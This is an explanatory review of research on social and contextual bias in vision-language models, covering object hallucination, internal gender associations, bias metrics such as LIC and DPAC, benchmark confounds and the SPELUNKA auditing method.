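recognition gap = P(yes | target and companion) − P(yes | target alone)

hallucination gap = P(yes | companion alone) − P(yes | neither)

Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers for the objects in COCO.

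| Model | Target and companion | Target alone | Companion alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Recognition fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the companion was absent, and hallucinations were about 5 to 23 times as common when it was present. Hosseini and colleagues report an increase of at least 18 times on ImageNet, but their figures for Qwen3.5 on that dataset, 18.8% and 1.9%, give a ratio of only about 10.

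Choosing the companion with the largest gap probably exaggerates the effect, because some gaps will be large by chance. A comparison with a random baseline suggests that the associations are real, but the photographs also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be partly hidden or an unusual type. The main test used only yes-or-no questions, though many of the same errors also appeared in free descriptions.

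Prompting the models to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues did not help. With this prompt, all three models in this test hallucinated more often in pictures with the companion. LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%.

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the target object from photographs by deleting the visual tokens that covered it before the encoder processed them. In COCO pictures, three open models still reported the missing object 35% to 40% of the time when its usual companion was present, and about 15% of the time when the companion was absent.

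These rates are higher than those for ordinary photographs without the object, perhaps because the models had not been trained on pictures with missing pieces. The gap may also preserve the object's rough outline, which could hint at what was removed. When the whole picture was black, Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 reported objects only 4% to 7% of the time, and LLaVA never did. So the question alone rarely made a model report an object, and most of these hallucinations depended on the surroundings.

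### A female association that fades inside the model

If a worker is facing away or covered in protective gear, a model's gender associations may conflict. For example, it may associate nurses with women but also treat an unidentified person as a man by default. Arnau Marin-Llobet, Simon Henniger and Mahzarin Banaji examined this conflict in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, 60 for each, and discarded any with visible signs of gender.

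Three of the four open models almost never mentioned gender when asked what the person was doing. When told to guess the person's gender, all four usually answered "male", even for jobs held mostly by women. About 92% of US hairdressers are women, but the models called 88% to 97% of the pictured hairdressers male. Make-up artist was the only occupation that all four models usually labelled female.

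To find out what the models associated with the pictures internally, the researchers examined the visual tokens as they passed through the language model. Each layer changes the vector for each token. The researchers converted these vectors so that they could compare them with the model's word embeddings, then found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms:

score = (number of female words − number of male words) / 20

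If 14 of the nearest words were female and 6 were male, the score would be 0.4. A negative score means a male association. A picture's score is the average for the 5% of its tokens with the strongest associations. As a check, the researchers measured a picture of an empty kitchen, which scored close to zero. Adding a man or a woman moved the score in the expected direction, and the change came from the part of the picture showing that person.

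Firefighters and construction workers had a male association from the early layers to the last. Nurses and make-up artists had a female association that peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then weakened. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers had a more moderate female association that collapsed near the end and sometimes became male. The models usually called these people male. No occupation with a male association in the middle layers got mostly female answers.

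Changing the colour of one item of clothing had a large effect on Qwen2-VL's gender associations. A pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers, although the model still associated them more with men. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female association for nurses compared with blue scrubs.

The late fading also appeared, in a milder form, in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so later training seems to have strengthened the pattern rather than created it.

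The middle-layer association affects the answer, since removing a gender direction from those layers reduced "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30%. But some of the collapse in the last layer may accompany the "male" answer without causing it. These models produce their answer from the vector at the end of the prompt, which takes in information from the visual tokens before the last layer changes them, so those changes come too late to affect the answer.

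### Does a larger model rely less on context?

Sarridis and colleagues compared size with accuracy across their 194 CLIP-type models, which had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation, which measures how closely the order by size matches the order by accuracy, was 0.68 on ImageNet's standard recognition test.

The other two tests scored each model on the group where it did worst. In one, models had to identify whether celebrities had blonde hair, and the worst group was usually blonde men. The correlation fell to 0.48 on that test and was only 0.05 on the test with cars pasted into misleading scenes.

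These correlations could reflect other differences between the models, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On the car test, larger models scored an average of 4.2 points lower, but they did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Because the effect varied so much, the average is weak evidence that size itself lowers accuracy. In one family, accuracy fell from 82% to 34% and then rose to 50% as the models grew.

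Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the added object both matched the type of car, and 0.16 when neither did.

Vo and colleagues found a similar problem in two families of open models that write answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 53% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so 68% of the time. The figures were 59% for the smaller Pixtral model and 72% for the larger one. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that increasing model size solves the problem.

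### Vision, language or the connection between them?

An encoder can produce biased results without a language model. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* compared associations in the embeddings of two CLIP models and BLIP-2 with the results of searches that used them. In one test, the researchers measured whether each face was closer to positive or negative words, then checked how positive its 500 best-matching words were. Across 114 analyses, the average rank correlation between the associations in the embeddings and the search results was 0.83.

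A high correlation is partly built into this design because both measurements depend on the same embeddings. But the correlation varied by group: in one test of BLIP-2, it was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.86 for white women. It was often higher in the larger of the two CLIP models. These results show that an encoder's associations can affect a search, but they don't show how much those associations affect a written description.

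Hosseini and colleagues tested an encoder for the companion effect by training simple classifiers to recognise objects from its output. Recognition was about 6 percentage points lower without the usual companion, close to the gap for the complete Qwen2-VL model. They conclude that the bias is in the encoder. However, the classifiers can learn to rely on a companion even if the encoder represents the target well. The gap remained when they changed the classifiers' training data, so what the classifiers learned is probably not the whole explanation.

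Vo and colleagues found a different problem with the extra-legged animals. They trained classifiers to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones using the vectors at several stages of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, then compared the classifiers' accuracy with that of the model's own answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of the encoder | 95.3% |
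| After the connecting layer | 91.2% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% |

The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. But the language model's last layer still contains enough information to separate most of the pictures, so the model seems to keep the evidence without using it in its answer.

However, the classifiers may have detected traces of editing instead of legs, because the extra legs were added with an image editor. Part of the model's trouble with animals may also be a general weakness in counting. It distinguished four plain rectangles from five with only 66% accuracy, although the encoder's output allowed 99%, and rectangles have no familiar number that could have biased its answer.

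Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the gender associations in their study to the vision encoder. They point out that the female association faded in the late layers when they gave a model a picture of a nurse, but grew stronger when they gave it only the word "nurse". However, this fading also takes place in the language model's layers. So even if the encoder supplies the association, the language model changes it, and treats a pictured nurse differently from the word "nurse".

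The cause therefore seems to depend on the error. The encoder probably contributes when a model misses a hydrant in a warehouse. With the five-legged animals, the main problem seems to be that the language model doesn't use what the encoder detected.

Results from Molmo-72B, an open model that can mark the position of each object, support this explanation. It counted the legs correctly in 49% of the altered animal pictures overall, and in 90% of those where it marked positions. The model itself selected which pictures to mark, which may have affected the comparison. On altered logos, it got only 9% right even when it marked positions. A car's badge often takes up very little of the picture, so in those cases the encoder may have missed the change.

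## How is bias in descriptions measured, and can the measurements be trusted?

The simplest way to measure gender bias in captions is to count gender words. A researcher can count how often a model calls a woman a man, or divide the number of captions about men by the number about women. Both figures are easy to interpret, but neither measures bias in the rest of the caption. Suppose a model always gets the gender right but adds a kitchen to its captions about women and a skateboard to its captions about men. Its error count would be zero even though its captions were stereotyped.

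Counting group words is even less useful for skin tone, which captions rarely mention. A researcher could instead count how often a gender word appears with another word, such as "cooking", but this can miss what the caption means. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, point out that this method counts "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated activities. It also counts "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" as the same.

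### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

Hirota and colleagues proposed a measure that uses the whole caption, called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). If captions describe women and men in the same way, then removing the gender words should make it impossible to tell which gender a caption is about. LIC tests this as follows:

1. Take pictures of people with gender labels, with equal numbers of women and men, and collect both human captions and the model's captions for them.
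2. Blank out gender words, so that "a woman in a white dress" becomes "a ___ in a white dress".
3. In the human captions, also blank out any word that the model never uses. People have larger vocabularies, and their rarer words would make the comparison unfair.
4. Train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions.
5. Score both classifiers on new captions and subtract one score from the other.

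The formulas are:

score = (1/N) Σ c_i × r_i

LIC = score(model captions) − score(human captions)

Here N is the number of captions, c_i is the classifier's confidence in its guess about caption i, and r_i is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose there are four pictures. The classifier predicts three genders correctly from the model's captions, with confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, so the score is 2.0 / 4 = 0.50. It predicts two correctly from the human captions, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, so the score is 1.6 / 4 = 0.40. LIC is the difference, 0.10, or 10 on the 0–100 scale that the researchers use. A positive value means that the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human captions do, which is a form of bias amplification.

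All nine captioning models the researchers tested had a positive LIC, from 3.7 to 11.8. The model with the highest score was trained with the Equalizer, the method from *Women also Snowboard* that makes a model base its gender words on the person.

| Measure | Without the Equalizer | With the Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender errors | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Captions about men for each caption about women | 2.89 | 1.91 |
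| LIC | 7.2 | 11.8 |

The Equalizer reduced bias according to both counts of gender words, but it made the model the most biased of the nine according to LIC. Hirota and colleagues think this may be because the rest of the caption contained more stereotyped words.

### What else can raise the score

Some of the clues a classifier uses are not stereotypes. A caption that correctly mentions a dress or a beard reveals something about gender, so a model that describes clothes more often than human captioners do could have a positive LIC even if everything it describes is in the image.

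Overconfident classifiers can also inflate the score. Hirota and colleagues give 25 as the score for unbiased captions, because a classifier with no clues would be right half the time and 50% confident. But a classifier that guesses at random with 80% confidence would score 40, and the human captions in their main experiment scored 38 to 40. A score well above 25 therefore doesn't prove that captions reveal gender. Subtracting the two scores removes this error only if both classifiers are equally overconfident.

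This also affects an experiment on where the bias comes from. When the researchers hid the people in the pictures, the score for a model called Oscar fell from 48.5 to 39.7. When they also hid the object most closely associated with gender, it fell only to 39.0. Because this is still far above 25, they concluded that the language model produces much of the bias. But a language model can infer a hidden person's gender only from clues in the rest of the scene. It may exaggerate small clues, but if there were none, the high score would have to come from the classifier.

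The result also depends on the type of classifier. NIC, the model with the lowest LIC, scored 3.7 with one text encoder and −0.8 with another. The negative score would mean no amplification. Hirota and colleagues consider LIC robust because NIC always ranked lowest and the Equalizer model highest, but some models in between changed rank.

### What DPAC changes

Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring directional bias amplification in image captions using predictability*, developed a replacement called DPAC (Directional Predictability Amplification in Captioning). LIC gives one number, whereas DPAC has separate scores for gender-to-context and context-to-gender bias. For the gender-to-context score, a classifier again guesses gender from a caption without gender words. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the gender given the object into the probability of the object given the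 gender:

Ψ = average of P(gender | masked caption) × P(object) / P(gender)

This assumes that the object is the only important clue left in the caption. For the context-to-gender score, the researchers blank out the objects instead, and the classifier guesses the missing objects.

DPAC also differs from LIC in how it handles words the model never uses. If a model never uses "stick" or "baby", LIC turns "a man is holding a stick" and "a woman is holding a baby" into the same sentence. This hides a difference in the human captions and makes the model look worse by comparison. DPAC replaces each unfamiliar word with the closest word the model does use, such as "fruit" for "blueberry", and blanks it out only if nothing is close enough. When Nair and colleagues used this substitution with LIC, the human captions' score rose for all eight models they tested. For one model, FC, it rose by about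 5 points, as much as the whole amplification they report for FC under LIC.

Finally, DPAC divides the difference between the model's captions and the human ones by their sum:

DPAC = (Ψ_model − Ψ_human) / (Ψ_model + Ψ_human)

If the two values are 0.12 and 0.10, DPAC is 0.02 / 0.22 ≈ 0.09. If a better classifier doubled both values, the simple difference would double to 0.04, but DPAC would still be 0.09.

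Nair and colleagues tested whether this makes the results more stable by ranking the eight models with three different text encoders in the classifier. The table shows the ranks of four of the models, from 1 for the least amplification to 8 for the most. The DPAC ranks are for context-to-gender bias.

| Model | LIC rank with each encoder | DPAC rank with each encoder |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
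| Oscar | 7, 8, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Transformer | 8, 5, 8 | 6, 6, 6 |
| NIC with Equalizer | 3, 1, 6 | 8, 8, 8 |

Transformer's LIC score was 29.6, 5.2 or 3.1, depending on the encoder, and 8.7 in the original study. LIC scores from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers used the same classifier.

Stable rankings could still be wrong, so a test with a known answer is more informative. Nair and colleagues covered more and more of each person in the COCO pictures and trained the captioning model FC on each version, which forced it to rely increasingly on the surroundings to choose gender words. DPAC's context-to-gender score for the model's captions rose from 12.3 to 22.4. LIC's score went from 68.2 to 69.1, then 62.6 and 67.2, with no clear trend.

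Some of the DPAC results are puzzling, though. Nair and colleagues' statement that all the models amplify bias is true only of context-to-gender bias. All eight gender-to-context scores were negative, from −9 to −39, which would mean that the models' captions were less biased than the human ones. The Equalizer model, which was designed to reduce context-to-gender bias, had the highest score for it, which is hard to reconcile with the model's lower rate of gender errors.

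DPAC ignores verbs, so it treats a man eating a steak and a man cooking one as equivalent. To find the closest words, it uses GloVe, an older set of word embeddings with its own gender biases. Like LIC, it requires researchers to choose and label the groups beforehand, so they can't use either measure to search for associations that nobody has thought of.

### When the background changes the result

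Most tests of newer models have no human captions to compare with, so researchers compare a model's answers about pictures of women with its answers about pictures of men. But women and men tend to appear in different surroundings in ordinary photographs, which can make the answers differ even if the model ignores gender.

Suppose a model says that someone could be a nurse in 60% of indoor pictures and 20% of outdoor ones, whoever is shown. If 70% of the women and 40% of the men are indoors, then:

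women: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

men: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

The model uses "nurse" 12 percentage points more often for women than for men, although gender had no effect on any answer. The gap still matters to the women who receive those answers, but changing how the model responds to faces would not reduce it.

In a 2025 study, *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tested how much this affects four widely used sets of photographs. They first trained classifiers to guess gender from a single feature, such as a list of the objects in the picture or the background with the person blacked out. They then altered each feature slightly and measured the models' gender bias again. In a separate check, the changes did not affect whether human viewers could recognise the person's gender.

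The study tested six models that write answers and five CLIP-type models. The writing models answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?" with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and their bias score was the difference in "yes" answers between pictures of men and pictures of women. For the CLIP-type models, the score was the gender imbalance among the top 1,000 pictures in searches such as "a photo of a doctor". The table gives the largest relative change in the bias score for each feature.

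| Feature | Accuracy of guessing gender from it | Alteration | Largest change, writing models | Largest change, CLIP-type models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 56–68% | Shifted hues | 26% | 7% |
| Lighting | 50–60% | Changed brightness | 10% | 13% |
| Objects | 71–81% | Blacked out 10–30% of objects | 74% | 25% |
| Background | 58–66% | Blurred | 203% | 51% |

Even slight alterations to the photographs could change bias scores greatly. The weakest blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166% on one set of photographs. The alterations also changed which models looked fairest. On another set, blacking out some objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased text-generating model to the second most biased.

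These percentages exaggerate some of the changes because they are relative. The researchers left out gaps below half a percentage point, but a gap that grew from 0.6 to 1.6 points would count as a change of 167%. The effects were also erratic. For Qwen2-VL, blacking out 10% of the objects in one set changed the score by 41%, blacking out 20% changed it by 2%, and 30% changed it by 69%. If the only cause were that the model lost clues about gender, the effect should grow more steadily. Some of the change may come from small gaps that are unstable anyway, or from the model's reaction to black patches.

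Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a set of real photographs without such differences, because features like colour and background are too hard to label and balance. They recommend that researchers report how much each bias score changes when the pictures are altered. They would trust a model with a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% more than one with a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest combining the two figures:

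β = bias × (1 + α × change)

The weight α determines how much instability counts. With α = 1, the stable model scores 0.055 and the unstable one 0.045, so the formula ranks the unstable model as better, contrary to the researchers' preference. The stable model ranks as better only if α is greater than 2. Reporting bias and instability separately avoids this problem and shows readers when a low bias score may be due to chance in which pictures were used.

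### Tests that models can pass without looking

A benchmark can also fail because the picture has too little influence on the answer. In *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked for this by running several benchmarks with and without the pictures. They tested three LLaVA models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of CLIP.

In VLStereoSet, a model chooses a caption for a picture from options that include a stereotyped one. Without the picture, the four models tested chose the stereotyped caption about 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Adding the picture lowered the figure by only about 5 percentage points for three models and 15 for the fourth. This benchmark therefore mostly measures bias in response to text. On PATA, which offers flattering and offensive captions, the models did no better with the pictures than without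 them.

VisoGender, which asks models to choose the right pronoun for someone pictured at work, was too easy for the LLaVA models. When the picture showed only one person, they were right at least 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare. Gemini chose the female option about 95% of the time and so scored close to 50%. Sasse and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety filter interfered.

A harder version of the test put the wrong gender in the question, for example by asking about "a woman" when the picture showed a man. Accuracy for the largest LLaVA model fell from 99% to 80% with one person in the picture, and from 88% to 57% with two. These drops show how easily text can mislead a model even when the picture is clear, which is not the same as gender bias.

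Sasse and colleagues prefer portrait collections, where the pictures clearly affected the results, but their fairness measure for these is questionable. It divides the lowest rate of "yes" answers for any group by the highest, so a perfect score requires equal rates. If 40% of the women and 1% of the men in a collection wore heavy make-up, a model that was right every time would score only 2.5%. This may explain why the LLaVA models recognised heavy make-up much better than CLIP did but scored worse for fairness, a result the researchers find troubling.

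### Changing only the face

Counterfactual images avoid the problem of different surroundings. Chen and colleagues compared their face-only edits with the ordinary photographs in VisBias and found that Gemini's salary answers differed less by gender and race on the edited images. The gender differences were about half as large.

Some of the remaining differences were extreme. The researchers had models choose which of two people earned more, and compared every pair of the ten combinations of race and gender. In 79% of these pairs, Gemini chose the same group more than nine times in ten. The figure was 71% for GPT-5, 63% for Llama 3.2 and 59% for Qwen3-VL.

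The instructions make these results harder to interpret. The models were instructed to estimate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if the judgement was a stereotype. If a model has learned that people associate wealth with white men, choosing the white man would follow this instruction correctly. The results therefore show that the models have learned the stereotype and can apply it to a face, but not that they would do so without such an instruction.

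Models still chose higher salaries for men when asked about one person at a time, without that instruction. The evidence was weaker when models recommended a salary for a job applicant. With all six occupations combined, race had a statistically significant effect for Llama but not for GPT-5 or Gemini, and gender had no significant effect for any of them. Effects sometimes went in opposite directions in different occupations, so they could partly cancel out in the combined result.

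Editing a face can introduce other differences too. Chen and colleagues found that 12% of the edited faces had a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph. A woman's face on a man's body might also look odd. When the researchers looked only at pictures in which the new face matched the original person's gender, the salary gap between men and women was about 11%, compared with 13% overall, so mismatched bodies don't explain most of it.

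The results were less reassuring when Chen and colleagues remade a quarter of the set with a second image editor. The gender gap in GPT-5's salary answers kept the same direction in all six occupations, but the gap in Gemini's did so in only half, which is what chance would produce. This shows that the direction of a small gap can depend on the editing software, but the comparisons used only two photographs per occupation, too few to show how often this happens in the full set.

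### Descriptions and form-filling

A model may be careful when asked directly about someone's income or education, so *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also used ordinary tasks in which bias might appear indirectly. Its 700 photographs came from Google Images, with ten for each combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations. Five models and the image generator Midjourney, which can also describe pictures, each wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph, or 11,200 per model.

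The researchers listed words that appeared significantly more often for one group, using white people and men as the reference groups. "Nurse" was associated with women and "doctor" with men. "Muslim" appeared only on the lists for women and Middle Eastern people. Descriptions of Black and Asian people used the words "Black" and "Asian" much more often than descriptions of white people used "white".

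Many other words on these lists probably describe what the photographs showed. "Pasta" was distinctive for white people in four of the six systems, and "laptop" for Asian people in five. The pasta result is more likely to come from photographs of white cooks with pasta than from a stereotype. "Hijab" may accurately describe what many of the Middle Eastern women were wearing. Each occupation in the set has equal numbers of women and men, so more frequent use of "nurse" for women would suggest a stereotype, but only if the photographs of male nurses showed the job just as clearly.

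The second indirect task used a form with 20 fields, including age, race, religion, job and hobbies. The researchers filled in five at random, gave the form to the model as an image and asked it to guess the rest. Only GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced usable answers, on 400 forms each.

Huang and colleagues measured how much each answer changed the distribution of the others. For example, they compared the religions that a model chose on all the forms with those it chose when the form said "Asian". They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

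D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the distribution across all the forms and Q is the distribution across forms with the given answer. The divergence was at least 1 for 370 pairs of answers. Some of these associations were reasonable, such as assuming that a child is unmarried, so three people rated each pair from 1 (no bias) to 5 (severe bias). More than three-quarters of the pairs averaged 3 or higher, including the assumption that an athlete is Christian. All three models tended to link being Asian with Buddhism.

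The number of pairs is less reliable than it looks. Huang and colleagues excluded answers that appeared on only one form, but two or three forms are still too few to estimate a distribution, and some strong links may be coincidences. The forms also contain no pictures of people. They test associations between words that the model reads from an image, and any of these associations could come from the language model alone.

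### Measuring bias when models refuse

Refusals can make a biased model appear fair. If a model declines to guess anyone's job, a test that compares its guesses has nothing to measure, and some studies count refusals as unbiased answers. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting a photograph of a face as the user's own, alongside an unrelated request.

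Besides writing stories, the 20 models explained university-level terms and answered exam questions. For each task, the researchers measured how unequal the results were across groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages for gender and race combined.

| Task | What the researchers compared | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | The characters' jobs, personalities and other traits | 29.3 | 19.0 |
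| Explanations | Which explanation was more technical | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Exam questions | The share of correct answers | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Part of each score is due to chance. If a job appeared in 20 stories and gender made no difference, the stories would still split unevenly between male and female users about 82% of the time. Any uneven split raises the score, so even an unbiased model would score above zero. The gap between open and commercial models is more informative than the size of any one score, if their stories are similarly varied.

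Some differences between users' stories are also harmless. A model may reasonably give a woman a female main character, and the researchers do not count this as bias. They do count it as bias if female characters become nurses more often than male ones. In that case, the photograph may have determined only the character's gender, and the stereotype may come from the language model's associations with that gender.

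A model's bias on one task only weakly predicts its bias on another, with correlations between the three tasks ranging from −0.11 to 0.21. A model that writes unbiased stories could therefore still write biased image descriptions, so researchers need to test descriptions directly. Refusals are less of an obstacle in these tests because models generally accept requests such as "describe the image in detail". However, Hirota and colleagues argue that the objects and backgrounds in ordinary photographs would distort the results.

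Matched pictures would address that objection. Howard and colleagues collected descriptions of matched pictures on a large scale, but the pictures were AI-generated and the study's main measure, MaxToxicity, detects only offensive language. Chen and colleagues used edited photographs, which are more realistic, but did not have models describe them.

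## How can associations that nobody thought to test for be found?

A test built on a fixed list of associations can find only those on the list. Comparing how often a model calls men doctors and women nurses does not show whether it links piercings with rebellion, or smiling with being a good person. There are also far too many possible associations to list, since just 400 descriptions of people and 5,000 common words make two million pairs. *BiasDora* (Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) adds that models may have associations that people don't share, which even an expert on stereotypes would leave off the list.

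Newer methods search more widely. They differ mainly in what someone must still specify beforehand: the groups of people, the words or features to compare, or both.

### A longer list of words

Hamidieh and colleagues still used a list of words, but made it much longer. Their list, So-B-IT, has 374 words about subjects such as crime, health, work, religion and appearance. Some came from earlier studies and others from GPT-3.5. The researchers filtered GPT-3.5's suggestions by hand and kept about 40%. They put each word into a phrase such as "a photo of a nurse" and used four versions of CLIP to find the 100 faces in FairFace that best matched the phrase.

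FairFace has roughly equal numbers of people in each of 14 combinations of race and gender, so an unbiased search would return about 7% of its results from each. When the researchers searched for "homemaker" with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, more than half of the faces returned were of Indian women. A test of gender alone would have shown only that the model links housework with women. The occupation study by Desai and colleagues later found the same pattern in models that write answers.

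The researchers also compared each word's average similarity to one group's faces with its average similarity to all other faces. In OpenCLIP, Middle Eastern faces were on average just over one standard deviation closer to "terrorist" than other faces.

To look for a source of these associations, Hamidieh and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-400M for occupations that appeared with a gendered pronoun. Female pronouns made up 69% of those found with "nurse" and 26% of those found with "CEO". This fits OpenCLIP's gender associations, but the model was trained on a different dataset, LAION-2B. The count also didn't include race, so it cannot explain why "homemaker" returned Indian women in particular.

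Testing with the long list also suggested a side effect of debiasing. Of the four models, the one that had been debiased for gender had the least gender bias but the most racial bias, so an audit limited to gender would have rated it the best. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias can increase another. However, the debiased model used a different CLIP design from the original model they compared it with, which may account for some of the difference.

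### Groups without a word list

Raj and colleagues listed only the groups and let the models supply the words. They took about 400 descriptions of people, such as "pierced person", from an existing dataset covering nine areas, including disability, religion, nationality and social class. They had DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion generate pictures of these people, then asked GPT-4o and LLaVA to describe the pictures. The prompts asked for subjective impressions, for stereotypes, for immediate word associations, or for adjectives, nouns and verbs that suited the person.

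To find words that set one description apart, they used a standard score called tf-idf:

score(d, w) = tf(d, w) × idf(w)

Here tf is the number of times word w appears with description d, and idf is larger for words that appear with fewer descriptions. A word scores high if the models use it mainly about blind people, and close to zero if they use it about everyone.

A search this wide will produce some high scores by chance, and chance could also have produced some in the word lists from PAIRS. Raj and colleagues therefore tested each association for significance with a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows. With 10,000 comparisons, an association would need a p-value below 0.000005 instead of the usual 0.05. However, a rare but harmful association may not pass this test.

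The image descriptions linked blind people with "despair", pierced people with "rebellious" and students with "broke". They also linked alcoholics with "widowed", an association that few researchers would have thought to test for.

Some of these words could reflect stereotypes in the generated images rather than in the model describing them. To filter these out, Raj and colleagues also collected factual descriptions of the images and removed any association that appeared there. The remaining associations should come from the describing model, although a factual description could easily omit a sad expression that prompted "despair". Single words also lose their context. Raj and colleagues give the example of "black" appearing with "lawyer", where it may refer to a suit. One of the prompts explicitly asked for stereotypes, so some results show only that a model can produce a stereotype when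 asked.

### Features taken from captions

SPELUNKA, which Parent and colleagues published in October 2026, requires neither a list of groups nor a list of words. A user supplies a collection of images and a search query, and automatic captions provide the features to compare. This is the method that found too many Asian women among AIMv2's top results for "person". It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes every image. The main experiments used BLIP.
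2. A language model, Llama 3.1, extracts objects and descriptors from each caption as phrases of at most two words, such as "plaid shirt".
3. A clustering program groups phrases with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". Each group is an entity, and SPELUNKA drops those that appear fewer than ten times.
4. The encoder under test ranks all the images by their similarity to the query.
5. For each entity e, SPELUNKA subtracts its frequency in the whole collection from its frequency in the top results:

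Δ_obs(e) = p_top(e) − p_all(e)

A positive value means the encoder favours images with that entity. To guard against chance results, SPELUNKA repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the images and keeps an entity only if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Parent and colleagues generally report shifts of at least 5 percentage points.

### Why a biased captioner can still give the right direction

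BLIP makes mistakes and has biases, so its captions are an unreliable record of what the images contain. Parent and colleagues show that this need not reverse the result. Suppose a share p of the images really contain an entity. The captioner mentions it in a share α of those images, and wrongly mentions it in a share β of the others. The expected share of captions with the entity is:

p_obs = αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

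The same formula applies to the top results and to the whole collection. Subtracting one from the other cancels the β that stands alone:

Δ_obs = (α − β) × Δ_true

If the captioner is better than chance, α is greater than β, so captioning errors make the observed difference smaller than the true one without changing its sign.

For example, suppose people are smiling in 45% of the top results and 30% of the whole collection, a true difference of 0.15. Suppose also that the captioner detects 80% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10% of pictures without one. It then mentions smiling in 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 41.5% of the top results and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 31% of the collection. The observed difference is 0.105, which is 0.7 times the true one.

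The proof assumes that α and β are the same in the top results as in the whole collection, which may not be true. Captioners and encoders learn from similar image-text pairs, so the obvious smiles that raise an image's rank may also be the ones a captioner is most likely to mention. Suppose 28% of the top results show smiles, compared with 30% of the collection. If the captioner detects 90% of the smiles in the top results and 80% overall, and wrongly reports smiles in 10% of the other images in both, it will report smiling in 32.4% of the top results and 31% of the collection. Smiles will then seem more common in the top results when they are actually rarer. Parent and colleagues got broadly similar results with two other captioners, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, which is reassuring unless all three make the same kind of error.

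The formula also describes expected values, and a real search has a limited number of results. For k top results from n images, Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the observed difference is within this distance of its expected value:

ε = √[ ½ (1/k + 1/n) × ln(4/δ) ]

With 2,000 images, the largest number used for any concept, and the top 100 as results, ε is about 0.15 at 95% confidence. The guarantee would not cover the difference of 0.105 in the example, or most of the reported shifts. Shifts smaller than ε may still be real, because the bound is cautious and the resampling test is more sensitive, but the evidence for them comes from that test, not from the proof.

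If the captioner never mentions a feature, α and β are both zero, so the observed difference is zero however strongly the encoder favours that feature. For example, captions rarely describe anyone as white, so SPELUNKA could miss a preference for white faces.

### What SPELUNKA found

When Parent and colleagues used AIMv2 to search the FairFace collection for "good", smiling faces were over-represented in the top results. Projection debiasing, which removes a concept from an embedding, reduced the share of smiling faces in those results to about their share of the whole collection.

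To test whether such shifts come from the encoder or from one set of photographs, the researchers repeated the search for "person" on a second collection of faces, UTKFace. Of the 15 comparable significant shifts, 14 had the same direction, far more than the seven or eight expected by chance, though some entities count more than once because they appeared with several encoders. The sizes of the shifts were less stable. For example, the shift for "shirt" in one version of CLIP fell from 6.1 percentage points to 0.4.

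To test SPELUNKA on a planted feature, the researchers turned half of a set of photographs of televisions black and white, then searched the set for "expensive" with CLIP. SPELUNKA identified black-and-white as the feature with the largest shift, and none of the top 20 results were black and white. If colour made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in a million.

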